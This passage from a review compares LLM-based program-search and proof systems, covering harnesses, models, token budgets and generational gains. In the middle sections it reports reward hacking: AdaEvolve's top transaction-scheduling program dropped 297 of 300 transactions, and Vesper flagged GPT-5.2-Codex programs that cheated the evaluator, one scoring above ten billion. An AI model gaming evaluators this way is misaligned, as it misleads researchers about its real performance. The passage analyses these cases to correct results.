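A better model usually made more difference than training did. On all three of EvoTune's tasks, the trained Llama model did worse than the untrained Granite model. On each of the three problems where ThetaEvolve ran both of its models, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model had a better average than the trained 1.5-billion-parameter one. On circle packing, the smaller model's best trained run reached 2.5225 after 200 rounds of 512 programs, or about 100,000 proposals. The AdaEvolve run with GPT-5 passed that score within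 seven. The harnesses and prompts differ, but the gap is too large for those differences alone to explain.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran TTT-Discover with Qwen3-8B, which matched the best known result on circle packing but did worse than the larger gpt-oss-120b on three other problems. On minimum overlap, where lower is better, Qwen3-8B scored 0.380932, slightly worse than the best human result of 0.380927, while gpt-oss-120b beat both that result and AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. The other two problems were inequalities about overlapping functions. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) presents a later method for training Qwen3-8B that also matched the best known circle packing result, in runs of about 32 hours on a single graphics card.

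*Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trains only a small model, which suggests changes in words, while a stronger model with fixed weights writes the code. On a problem about packing irregular pieces into a board, a trained 8-billion-parameter model paired with gpt-oss-120b scored 83.19. Training gpt-oss-120b itself gave a score of 83.72 but cost more than twice as much. Training the small model therefore gave nearly all the benefit of training the large one.

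The model that writes the code mattered far more. Replacing gpt-oss-120b with GLM-5.2 raised the score from 83.19 to 91.89, above the best human result of 89.10. But GLM-5.2 scored only 78.36 in OpenEvolve, below both gpt-oss-120b results. On this problem, better search more than made up for a weaker model, and a stronger model still brought a large gain with the better search. The comparison also reflects a difference in effort, because OpenEvolve had 500 iterations while the main GLM-5.2 run made up to 3,840 attempts.

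A small model can also benefit from a stronger model's work by refining an already very good solution. ThetaEvolve's record on one of the inequalities, 1.503133, was slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 1.503164 (lower is better). Wang and colleagues obtained it by starting from AlphaEvolve's solution, which Gemini models had helped to find. Without that solution, their model reached 1.5068.

### No harness was best everywhere

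Using better search to make up for a weaker model assumes that some harnesses are reliably better than others. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 30 harnesses, four models and three problems, using more than 3.1 million proposals. Their baseline always asks the model to change the best program so far. They added features of OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover to it one at a time, leaving out TTT-Discover's training. Within each combination of model and problem, every harness got the same number of proposals.

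No harness was reliably better than the baseline across the 12 combinations. The strongest candidate, which worked from a randomly chosen earlier program 20% of the time, had a p-value of 0.023. Testing so many harnesses makes a lucky result likely, and correcting for that raised the p-value to 0.678. The complete versions of OpenEvolve did worst overall. Some features helped greatly with one model or problem but did harm with another.

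Choosing the harness during the run worked better, though the improvement from search alone was modest. Gupta and colleagues simulated a policy that starts 12 partial runs with different harnesses, drops the weakest at three checkpoints and finishes only one. At equal cost, it averaged 85.75, compared with 84.35 for the baseline and 82.49 for a harness picked at random.

LEVI was not among the harnesses they tested, and they did not study varied starting programs like the ones it uses. Their result gives reason to doubt that LEVI's advantage extends to all problems, but it does not contradict the advantage LEVI showed. Other work adds to the doubt. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) reports that the ranking of search strategies changes with the budget. On one task, the strategy that was worst with a single run became the best with 40. In *Apodex Discovery* (2026), the harness OpenHands ranked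 second of four with a Claude Opus model and last with a GPT model. A harness that makes up for a weak model in one setting may therefore do little for a different weak model.

### Whether small models inherit progress with a delay

The main objection to the case for substitution is that the cheap models are products of the same general progress as the expensive ones. Those in LEVI date from 2025 or later, and ThetaEvolve's 8-billion-parameter model learned partly from the output of DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger. If cheap models become good enough for a task some time after frontier models do, their results still follow the general trend, with a delay.

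Suppose a task requires a model that scores 140 on Epoch AI's general capability index in an ordinary harness, but only 133 in a better one. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, leading models would reach 133 half a year before they reach 140. If small models trail leading models by a year and a half, they would reach 133 one year after leading models reach 140. Better search makes the result possible sooner and on cheaper models, but the date still depends on how fast models improve.

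This picture assumes that a task requires some minimum level of ability. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) describes a similar "capability gate" that a model either passes or fails. LEVI's results on load balancing look like those of a model that failed such a gate, while its results on transaction scheduling are consistent with even the small model having passed.

The experiments by Gupta and colleagues allow a small test of the objection. Two of their models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, are similar in size but came out less than a year apart, and both had 1,600 proposals per run. The table gives their scores out of 100 with the baseline harness and with the policy that chooses among harnesses during the run:

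| Problem | Older model, baseline | Older model, best policy | Newer model, baseline | Newer model, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 78.4 | 79.2 | 93.6 | 94.6 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 24.5 | 35.1 | 56.1 | 52.4 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 95.4 | 95.5 | 96.1 | 96.3 |

The newer model with the baseline search policy beat the older model with the better policy on all three problems. On the Heilbronn problem, better search added 11 points to the older model's score, while switching to the newer model added 32. The newer model, Qwen3-4B, is about a third larger than the older one, which may explain part of the gain. Even so, this is direct evidence that general progress in small models improves search results.

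However, more proposals made up for a weaker model on the inequality. The older 3-billion-parameter model scored 95.4 with 1,600 proposals per run, while gpt-oss-120b scored 94.3 with 160. FunSearch had already set records with small models in 2023, so some discoveries can be made without better models.

If every success with a cheap model counts as delayed progress, no result from a current model can count against the objection. A fair test would run an old model, such as Code Llama 34B from August 2023, and a 2026 model of similar size, each in one of the best harnesses of 2026 and in a simple one. Every run would use the same evaluator, starting program and number of proposals, with no ideas or starting solutions from a larger model.

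If better search can replace general progress in models, the old model should come close to the new one in the better harness, even on tasks with plenty of room for improvement. If small models benefit from that progress only after a delay, the old model should improve but level off well below the new one. Load balancing would be a good task to include, because LEVI's small model stopped improving on it. Ten or more runs per combination would help.

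Two precautions would make the result easier to interpret. An old model may fail because it can't follow the harness's instructions, as one small model did in *X-evolve*, so the researchers should adapt the prompts and report how many of its programs run. The new model's training data may also contain published solutions, and now very likely include programs for circle packing. Testing on problems without published solutions would prevent the new model from winning by recall.

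## What search adds when the same model is given an equal budget

Most of the comparisons so far set one harness against another. A more basic comparison gives one model the same budget twice, once inside a harness and once for independent sampling, where the model writes every program from the task description alone. The gap between the two results shows how much the search adds. If the gap is small, the model alone can achieve most of what the full system does.

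Even if the model scores about the same with and without the search, the comparison can't show how much the evaluator or the problem statement contributes, because both are the same in each case.

### The price of a proposal

Researchers usually compare a harness with sampling at an equal number of programs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM (2026) argue that this puts sampling at a disadvantage, because a proposal inside a harness uses far more text. They used GPT-5 mini to run OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 proposals for each harness on each task. The same model also wrote 8,000 independent programs for each task.

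One proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure and price text. An independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000, about a sixth as many on average. The prompt for a sample contains only the task, while the prompt for a proposal also contains the program to be edited and part of the store, both of which grow during the run. Some harnesses also make extra calls to guide the search, and a count of proposals leaves out those calls.

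On the Heilbronn triangle problem, for example, AdaEvolve used about 34,100 tokens per proposal, so a run of 200 proposals used 6.8 million. An independent sample used about 4,100 tokens, so the same number of tokens allows roughly 1,650 samples. Matching the number of proposals instead would allow only 200.

The harnesses also differ from each other in how many tokens they use per proposal. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve used 1.9 times as many as OpenEvolve, so comparing the two at 200 proposals each gives AdaEvolve nearly twice the token budget.

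### Results at equal tokens

Each ratio in the table is a harness's best score divided by the best score from independent sampling, so 1.00 is a tie. The first number in each cell compares them at the same number of proposals, and the second at the same number of tokens.

| Task | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.31 → 1.27 | 1.33 → 1.28 | 1.32 → 1.23 |
| Copying data between clouds | 1.02 → 0.99 | 1.05 → 1.05 | 1.06 → 1.05 |
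| Circle packing | 1.02 → 1.01 | 1.04 → 1.04 | 1.04 → 1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03 → 1.02 | 1.04 → 1.04 | 1.03 → 1.02 |
| Prism | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

With equal token budgets, the harness's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 cases and 23 to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues conclude that the advantage depends on the task, because editing a good program keeps improving it on the Heilbronn problem, while a fresh attempt is almost as good on the other tasks.

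They also describe the advantage of these systems as often an accounting artefact, but their own numbers only partly support this. The average ratio falls from 1.09 at equal proposals to 1.07 at equal tokens, and 11 of the 15 cases were already within 5% at equal proposals. Sampling did well without the extra attempts that equal tokens allow, and those attempts added little. Doubling the pool of samples to its full size improved the best circle packing by 0.00% and the best Heilbronn result by 1.37%. The largest gain was 3.63%, on copying data.

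The choice of budget favours sampling, as Oved and colleagues point out. They stopped each comparison where the pool of samples ran out. On the Heilbronn problem, 8,000 samples used about 33 million tokens, enough for only about 970 of the 8,000 AdaEvolve proposals they had recorded. Across all tasks, the comparison uses about a fifth of the recorded search. At that point the harnesses' results were still improving and those from sampling had nearly stopped, so search probably has a bigger advantage on a larger budget than the table shows.

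A small lead over sampling can also decide whether a system makes a discovery. In circle packing, the best human result had a sum of radii of 2.634, and AlphaEvolve improved it by less than 0.1%. If a search reaches 2.636 and leads sampling by 4%, sampling has reached only about 2.535, well short of the human record.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of cost. Providers usually charge several times more for tokens a model writes than for those it reads, and much of the extra text in a proposal is text the model reads. Suppose the model reads 22,000 tokens and writes 5,000 for a proposal, reads 1,000 and writes 4,000 for a sample, and writing costs eight times as much as reading. The proposal then uses 5.4 times as many tokens as the sample but costs only 1.9 times as much. At equal spending, the ratios would therefore probably lie between the two numbers in each cell, which are already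 close.

### A schedule with three transactions

The transaction scheduling task is to order 300 database transactions, in three batches of 100, so that they finish as early as possible. Oved and colleagues found that AdaEvolve's winning program scheduled only one transaction from each batch and left out the other 297. That program had given AdaEvolve a score 5.06 times as high as independent sampling's, at equal proposals and at equal tokens.

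The evaluator accepted this because it checked only that a schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, not that it contained all of them. The score is 1,000,000 / (1 + total time), so the program's total time of 46 gave it 21,277 points. The best program from EvoX scheduled all the transactions in a total time of 227 and scored 4,386.

Oved and colleagues then reran the leading programs from the harnesses and from sampling, and accepted only those that scheduled all 300 transactions. AdaEvolve's ratio at equal tokens dropped from 5.06 to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02, because the best program from each had left out part of the work.

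Only three of the 120 runs on this task ended with a program that cheated, but one is enough to distort the result when researchers report the best of many runs. Selection makes the problem worse within a run, because a program that cheats gets a high score and the harness keeps showing it to the model as an example to improve. In the worst run, the top 69 programs all used the same trick.

Other evaluators had similar gaps. The evaluator for copying data between clouds took its prices from data that the program submitted, so a program could understate its costs. On Prism, the best program in 22 of 120 runs failed a check on how many requests it served, and some served as few as 2% of requests. The circle packing and Heilbronn evaluators accepted no invalid programs.

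Several earlier comparisons in this field, including the one in *LEVI*, used transaction scheduling. Their scores, between about 3,900 and 4,500, are close to the roughly 4,400 that complete schedules reached here, so there is no obvious sign of this trick, though only checking the programs could rule it out.

### The same comparison with other models

Oved and colleagues repeated the two mathematical tasks with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and found the same pattern. With the same number of tokens, the harnesses beat sampling by 1 to 7% on circle packing and by 17 to 26% on Heilbronn triangles.

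Search helped much more on the three systems tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash than with GPT-5 mini. With Gemini, the harnesses won by 53 to 59% on copying data, 15 to 25% on transaction scheduling and 6 to 15% on Prism. The average ratio was 1.30 with Gemini and 1.02 with GPT-5 mini. The value of search therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and a near tie with one model is weak evidence about another.

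GPT-5 mini is the stronger of these two models on most general benchmarks. One explanation is that its first attempts were already good, which left less for search to improve, while Gemini 2.5 Flash needed several rounds of editing to get as far. If so, search adds less on a given task as models improve. Two models and three tasks are too few to establish this, and the models may also differ in how well they edit existing programs.

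### How much search is enough

A researcher can use a budget for independent samples, one long run, or something in between, such as many short runs or a few long ones. The IBM group studied this choice in *Evolution or Illusion?*, using the same three harnesses and five tasks. With about 800 proposals on Prism, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 proposals, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. With the full budget of 8,000, EvoX did best when it restarted after every 60 proposals.

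Restarting is partly a return to independent sampling, so these results suggest that many runs continue long after a restart would be more useful. They also make comparisons based on one long run per harness hard to interpret, because the chosen length may suit one harness and not another.

A simpler method keeps only one feature of evolutionary search. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, have the model write up to 512 separate edits of the best program so far, keep the winner and repeat:

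```
for _ in range(rounds):
    edits = [model.edit(best) for _ in range(512)]
    best = max(edits + [best], key=score)
```

The search keeps only the best program so far for the model to edit, and does not try to keep the proposals varied. In the baseline, repeated sampling, the model always edits the starting program instead. The two methods get the same number of model replies and differ only in whether the best program goes back into the prompt. Since each prompt contains one program either way, their token use should also be closer than in the IBM comparison.

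Beck and colleagues tested three problems, each with a different open model and three runs per method. On circle packing with gpt-oss-20b, only versions of hill sampling reached the top scores. Their best result, 2.635983085, beat ThetaEvolve's by less than a hundred-millionth, so the margin is less useful to know than the fact that such a simple method matched the elaborate ones. Reaching that result took 14 rounds, or about 7,200 replies, and under five hours on eight graphics processors.

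On Erdős' minimum overlap problem, where a lower score is better, hill sampling with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model reached 0.380898, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.380923. Repeated sampling also did well on average in the main test, but none of its runs matched the best hill sampling run. When Beck and colleagues replaced the Mistral model with gpt-oss-20b, the result improved to 0.380882.

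They then added features of larger harnesses to hill sampling on this problem, such as several top programs, deliberately varied programs, separate populations and the output from running the code. None gave a significant improvement, and most made the results worse. Three runs are too few to rule out a small benefit, and the test covers only one model on one problem. Still, the result agrees with that of Gupta and colleagues, who found no harness reliably better than a baseline that also edits the best program so far.

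The third problem asks for a set of whole numbers with many distinct differences but few distinct sums. Hill sampling had no significant advantage over repeated sampling on this problem, and all methods reached the same best score, about 96% of AlphaEvolve's. The starting program searched only numbers below 250, whereas the best known sets are sparse and can contain numbers in the millions. In a separate run with gpt-oss-20b, without that program and with a hint about sparse sets, the score rose to 99% of AlphaEvolve's. The model and the prompt changed together, so either could explain the improvement, but more search with the original prompt hadn't helped.

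Beck and colleagues also tried updating the models' weights during the search with evolution strategies, a method that makes small random changes to the weights and shifts them in the directions that score well. On circle packing, this raised the average score but lowered the best one. Versions that rewarded the best replies more heavily didn't fix this. TTT-Discover's training objective is meant to avoid the same mismatch between average and best scores.

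### Fewer proposals with more work in each

A fixed budget can also be used to make fewer proposals and put more work into each. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system in which a coding agent prepares each proposal. A coding agent is a language model that can open files, run programs and correct its own errors over many steps. In OpenEvolve, the model gives a single reply, and if the program crashes, the proposal is lost.

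They compared Vesper with OpenEvolve on packing 26 circles, with 40 million tokens per run. The table shows the better of two runs for each combination, with Vesper's check for cheating programs switched off:

| System and model | Programs | Tokens per program | Cost | Best sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.2-Codex | 1,510 | 26,500 | $245 | 2.5414 |
| Vesper, GPT-5.2-Codex | 452 | 89,600 | $391 | 2.6360 |
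| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 1,487 | 26,900 | $27 | 2.4809 |
| Vesper, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 110 | 369,600 | $42 | 2.6359 |

With both models, Vesper did much better than OpenEvolve while using far fewer programs. Vesper with the cheaper model also beat OpenEvolve with the more expensive one, at about a sixth of the cost. OpenEvolve's best score was 2.5414, and it had stopped at the same score with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in tests by Liu and colleagues. That three strong models ended at the same poor arrangement suggests that something in OpenEvolve or its set-up for this task, rather than the models, limits the search.

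Equal token budgets again cost different amounts of money. Ishibashi and colleagues therefore gave OpenEvolve 146 million tokens, enough to match Vesper's $391 cost, and it still reached only 2.502. That run used the general version of GPT-5.2, which had done worse in OpenEvolve than the Codex version, so the comparison was still not fully even.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that putting more effort into each program is more efficient than producing more programs. The experiment supports this for one task, but Vesper differs from OpenEvolve in many ways, and with only two runs per combination, luck could have had a large effect on the results. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) reports more mixed results. When both systems used the same DeepSeek model, a coding agent beat OpenEvolve on a travelling salesman solver and on industrial tasks. On a problem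 about ordering jobs through a series of machines, OpenEvolve came slightly closer to the reference results, with an average gap of 0.91% compared with the agent's 1.08%.

Coding agents also make it harder to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. An agent that runs its program, reads the error and fixes it before submitting does within one proposal what a search program would otherwise do over several. AI companies train general models to work this way, so some of the gain that used to come from better harnesses may now come from better models.

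Stronger models can also be better at exploiting the evaluator. In Vesper, a second agent flagged about 8% of the programs by GPT-5.2-Codex as cheating and none of those by GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The share rose to 17% when GPT-5.2-Codex could look up the results of earlier attempts. Without the check, the top recorded score was above ten billion, for a problem whose best known answer is about 2.6. A score that high is easy to spot as cheating, but subtler cheating could make a stronger model look better at discovery than it is.

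### Simple agents and full systems in mathematical proof

Proof search gives a harness less feedback, because a proof either passes the check or fails. The programs discussed here write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. An unfinished proof can contain the word `sorry` in place of a missing step, and the search ends when no `sorry` remains.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system whose results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. The team built a simple agent and an elaborate one. In the simple agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a proof, Lean reports the errors, and the model tries again. Several copies of this agent can work at once, but they share nothing.

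The full agent adds an evolutionary search in the style of AlphaEvolve, with a shared store of unfinished proofs. Lean does not score unfinished proofs, so the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash compares them and ranks them by how promising they look, and the search uses this ranking to select among them. The full agent can also call AlphaProof, an earlier system trained specifically to prove theorems in Lean, to fill in missing steps.

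Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on 353 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. They then gave those nine to the basic agent, which solved all of them.

For six of the nine problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues plot each agent's success rate against its cost. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on two of the hard problems, numbers 125 and 138, but only about half as cost-efficient on the other four. Giving the basic agent access to AlphaProof, without the evolutionary search, helped on two of the six and made no clear difference on the rest.

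The choice of problems favoured the full agent because it excluded any that only the basic agent could solve. That makes the basic agent's success on all nine more impressive. But the basic agent had 100 attempts at each problem, and the researchers already knew that each was solvable. Nobody has reported how many of the 353 problems it would have solved, and at what cost.

Removing the evolutionary search lost no solutions on this set, but when Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the basic agent solved none of the nine problems. AlphaProof on its own also solved none. The selection of problems exaggerates the effect of changing the model, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had already solved these nine and a smaller model might have solved others.

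When Tsoukalas and colleagues planned the project, simple agents were weak on competition problems, so the team chose to build a more elaborate agent. By the time they compared the two, language models had improved enough for the simple agent to keep up. They expect that the elaborate agent's remaining advantage on the hardest problems may shrink as models improve further.

The basic agent revises its proof after every error message instead of sampling independently, so these results don't show that feedback is unnecessary. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) compares the two methods on a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. Repeated revision of one proof succeeded in five rounds, while independent sampling had not succeeded after ten. This is a single problem, but the result fits the idea that correcting errors helps a proof more than maintaining a population of attempts.

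A newer prover, *h1* (2026), succeeded in 69% of single attempts on the same six problems, compared with 72% for the full AlphaProof Nexus agent. But it failed every time on problem 125, one of the two where the evolutionary search had saved money, because its attempts ran into Lean's time limits.

### Research results from single prompts

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems and hardly any visible search. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

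That is a success rate of about 9%, if progress counts as success. The full AlphaProof Nexus agent solved 2.5% of its Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures, also 9%, from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. These rates are weak evidence of which approach is better, because the problems and models were different and AlphaProof Nexus had to produce a complete proof in Lean. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026).

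The OpenAI results show that a strong enough model can produce new mathematics in large quantities without a store of earlier attempts or a program that selects among them. They don't show that it can do so with little compute. A model can reason at great length after one prompt, trying and abandoning many approaches, which is also a kind of search. An equal-budget test would require knowing how much compute each answer used and how the same model performs inside a harness.

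In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom write that announcements of solved problems are hard to interpret, partly because of undisclosed costs, unreported failures and unknown amounts of human help. Their benchmark avoids these issues by giving every model the same harness, the same 68 open Erdős problems and $300 for each. Bloom, who runs the online catalogue of Erdős problems, chose the 68 for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four models solved none.

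## Whether results have risen with each generation of models

If discovery systems inherit the progress of language models, their results should have improved with each generation since 2023. Google's work gives the longest series, because the company has built its systems on its own models throughout:

| Date | System | Underlying model | Amount of search | Problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
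| December 2023 | FunSearch | Codey | About a million proposals per run | Combinatorics, bin packing | Cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | Thousands of proposals | More than 50 mathematical problems, Google's infrastructure | New records on about 20% of the mathematical problems |
| November 2025 | AlphaEvolve | One expensive and one cheap model | 5 to 10 steps on one problem, a few hundred on another | 67 mathematical problems | Most records matched, several beaten |
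| 2026 | AlphaProof Nexus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | A few hundred dollars per solved Erdős problem | Formal proofs | 9 of 353 Erdős problems, 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences |
| August 2026 | Antigravity Teamwork | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Hours or days of work by teams of agents | Mathematics, computer science, engineering | Seven open problems solved |
| November and December 2026 | Cogentic | Gemini 4 | Several parallel drafts per round | Number theory, cryptography, game theory | Eight papers, one of which proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture |

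The third row has no version numbers because Georgiev and colleagues describe the two models they compared only by ability and price.

The results have become more impressive. FunSearch found single objects, such as a cap set, that a short program can construct and a test can check. By August 2026, Google (2026) was reporting that its agent teams had proved Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, a general theorem that no single example could establish, with proofs of more than 40 pages checked in Lean. But the harness and the type of problem changed along with the model at almost every step.

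### Number theory with Gemini 4

The most recent results concern a failure of unique factorisation. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but numbers in some larger systems can break down in several. For example, among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further. Adding a square root such as √−5 to the fractions gives a quadratic field. Every quadratic field has a class group, a finite group that measures how far unique factorisation fails.

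In 1984, the mathematicians Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made predictions about the statistics of class groups. One concerns the 5-torsion subgroup, the elements whose fifth power is the identity. Its size is always 1, 5, 25 or a higher power of 5. They predicted that its average size is exactly 2 over all imaginary quadratic fields, the ones that use the square root of a negative number. If 1 and 5 were the only sizes, the subgroup would have size 5 for a quarter of the fields.

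Mathematicians proved the corresponding statement for 3 in 1971 but made little progress on 5. The best earlier bound on the total over all fields up to size X, from 2000, was roughly X^(5/4). The number of such fields grows in proportion to X, so the average could still grow like X^(1/4), which is 1,000 when X is a trillion.

On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof that the average is exactly 2, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the Cogentic system, which produced the proof with an internal version of Gemini 4. According to *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证*, by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), Cogentic first proved that the average grows no faster than a power of log X, and then that it never exceeds some fixed limit. The team pushed for the exact value, and Cogentic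 showed that the average is greater than 1 before proving that it is 2.

Pagano worked out the central idea from the finished proof, extended it to all odd primes and gave it back to the agents. Cogentic used the extended idea to produce a second paper, which shows that a positive proportion of quadratic fields have a class group whose size is divisible by 3. A Lean check confirmed the main theorems of both papers.

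Cogentic's harness is much more elaborate than FunSearch's. A coordinating agent splits a problem into several directions, and separate agents write proofs in parallel. One group of reviewing agents then checks each draft, while another compares the drafts to find mistakes they share. When a draft fails, the system rechecks any correct intermediate results and saves them in a permanent record, along with the approaches that failed. 新智元 also reports that the coordinator is not allowed to guess the answer or favour an approach.

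A harness like this can greatly improve results with the same model. Tandemly's *The model scored 19%. The system scored 48%* (2026) describes an earlier Google DeepMind system that pursues several lines of work in parallel, stores failures and requires reviews. On the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% alone and 48% inside this system. Running Cogentic on Gemini 3.1 Pro would show how much of the new work depended on Gemini 4.

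Pagano's guidance further complicates the case of the December papers, but not that of six papers Google had posted a week earlier, which Cogentic produced with no human involvement after the first prompt, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*. One gives the first improvement since 1992 in the proven speed of randomised methods for factoring whole numbers, though a large constant in the formula makes the method slower in practice than existing ones. Another gives a fast method for finding approximate equilibria in two-player games and lowers the guaranteed error from about 1/3 to 1/5, according to 杨 (2026) in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*.

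Cogentic probably depends on its model more than FunSearch did, because it uses language models to review drafts as well as write them. A better model can therefore write better drafts and also find more of the errors in them before the final Lean check. FunSearch's evaluator was ordinary code, so a better model could improve only the proposals.

### The same problems with later models

The two main AlphaEvolve papers share several problems, so they might seem to provide a direct comparison. The table shows the results that Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2025 and those that Georgiev and colleagues reported in November:

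| Problem | May 2025 | November 2025 | Known change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5053 | 1.5032 | The prompt described a better optimisation method |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8962 | 0.961 | Much longer run |
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380924 | None |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 593 | None |

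Neither improvement can be attributed to a new model. On the first inequality, about overlapping functions, the team told AlphaEvolve about a method from earlier research. On the second, AlphaEvolve had reached 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Two other researchers then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based optimisation, and the AlphaEvolve team responded by running its own experiment for longer. After a few hours, AlphaEvolve also found that gradient methods worked well, and several hours later it had reached 0.961.

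The two unchanged values are probably the original results, because the November paper gives full details of experiments that the May paper only summarised. They don't show that runs with a newer model failed to improve on those results.

A hint alone can produce a gain of this kind. Georgiev and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to search for difference bases, which are small sets of whole numbers whose differences include every whole number from 1 to some limit. Without expert advice, AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record of 2.6571 (lower is better). When they gave it code for a known construction, it lowered the figure to 2.6390.

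Wang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model also beat AlphaEvolve's first result on the second inequality. It reached 0.9469, above the best human result of 0.9414, although each program had only 350 seconds to run, while AlphaEvolve's could run for hours. This again suggests that the method and running time mattered a great deal on this problem.

*h1* offers a cleaner comparison, in mathematical proof, because it keeps one simple loop fixed and changes the model inside it. The loop resembles AlphaProof Nexus's basic agent. After a failed submission, the loop summarizes the work so far for the next round. The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with the later GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 research conjectures with known solutions and on FATE-X, a set of 100 advanced algebra problems. Budgets are limits per problem.

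| Measure | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Budget needed to prove 66 conjectures | $25 | Under $9 |
| Most conjectures proved | 73 | 78 |
| FATE-X problems solved | 81 at $113 | 90 at $38 |

The later model solved more problems at a lower cost, which is good evidence that better models improve results in this harness. However, the two models come from different companies and aren't successive generations from one, and part of the saving could come from the prices the companies charge.

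In *OEIS Open* (2026), Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI tested successive models from the same companies on 100 open conjectures about number sequences. He gave each model the same simple agent and up to $200 per conjecture. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 43, the highest scores but only a few points above those of the previous generation. With one attempt at each of 100 conjectures, each score has a standard error of about five points, so the gain could be mostly luck.

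*MadEvolve* includes two pairs of successive Google models in a program search. The first two rows of the table come from Li and colleagues, and dividing one by the other gives the third:

| Share of proposals | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran successfully | 62.6% | 89.5% | 82.1% | 77.9% |
| Improved on the parent program | 25.7% | 32.9% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
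| Improved, among those that ran | 41% | 37% | 35% | 37% |

The newer Flash model improved programs more often than the older one because far fewer of its proposals failed to run. Among proposals that ran, its improvement rate was slightly lower. The two Pro models had the same overall rate, but with this many proposals the true difference could plausibly be up to about six percentage points in either direction. The models were used in the same runs and often started from different programs, so this was not a controlled comparison.

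### A two-by-two experiment

The series can't show how much the model contributed, because nearly every new model came with a new harness. AlphaEvolve edits more code than FunSearch did and gives its model longer prompts. It can also test a program for hours on many processors, while FunSearch was limited to about 20 minutes on one, and it can optimize several scores at once.

Separating these effects takes four combinations: the old and new models, each in the old and new harnesses. Suppose FunSearch with Codey scores 40 on some set of problems and AlphaEvolve with Gemini 2.0 scores 80. Each row below gives a different explanation of the gain:

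| Explanation | FunSearch, Codey | FunSearch, Gemini 2.0 | AlphaEvolve, Codey | AlphaEvolve, Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model matters | 40 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Only the harness matters | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| The gain requires both | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Google has run the first and last combinations, where all three explanations predict the same scores. Results for the middle two columns would distinguish them. The last row best fits Novikov and colleagues' account, in which larger models did not help FunSearch but do help AlphaEvolve.

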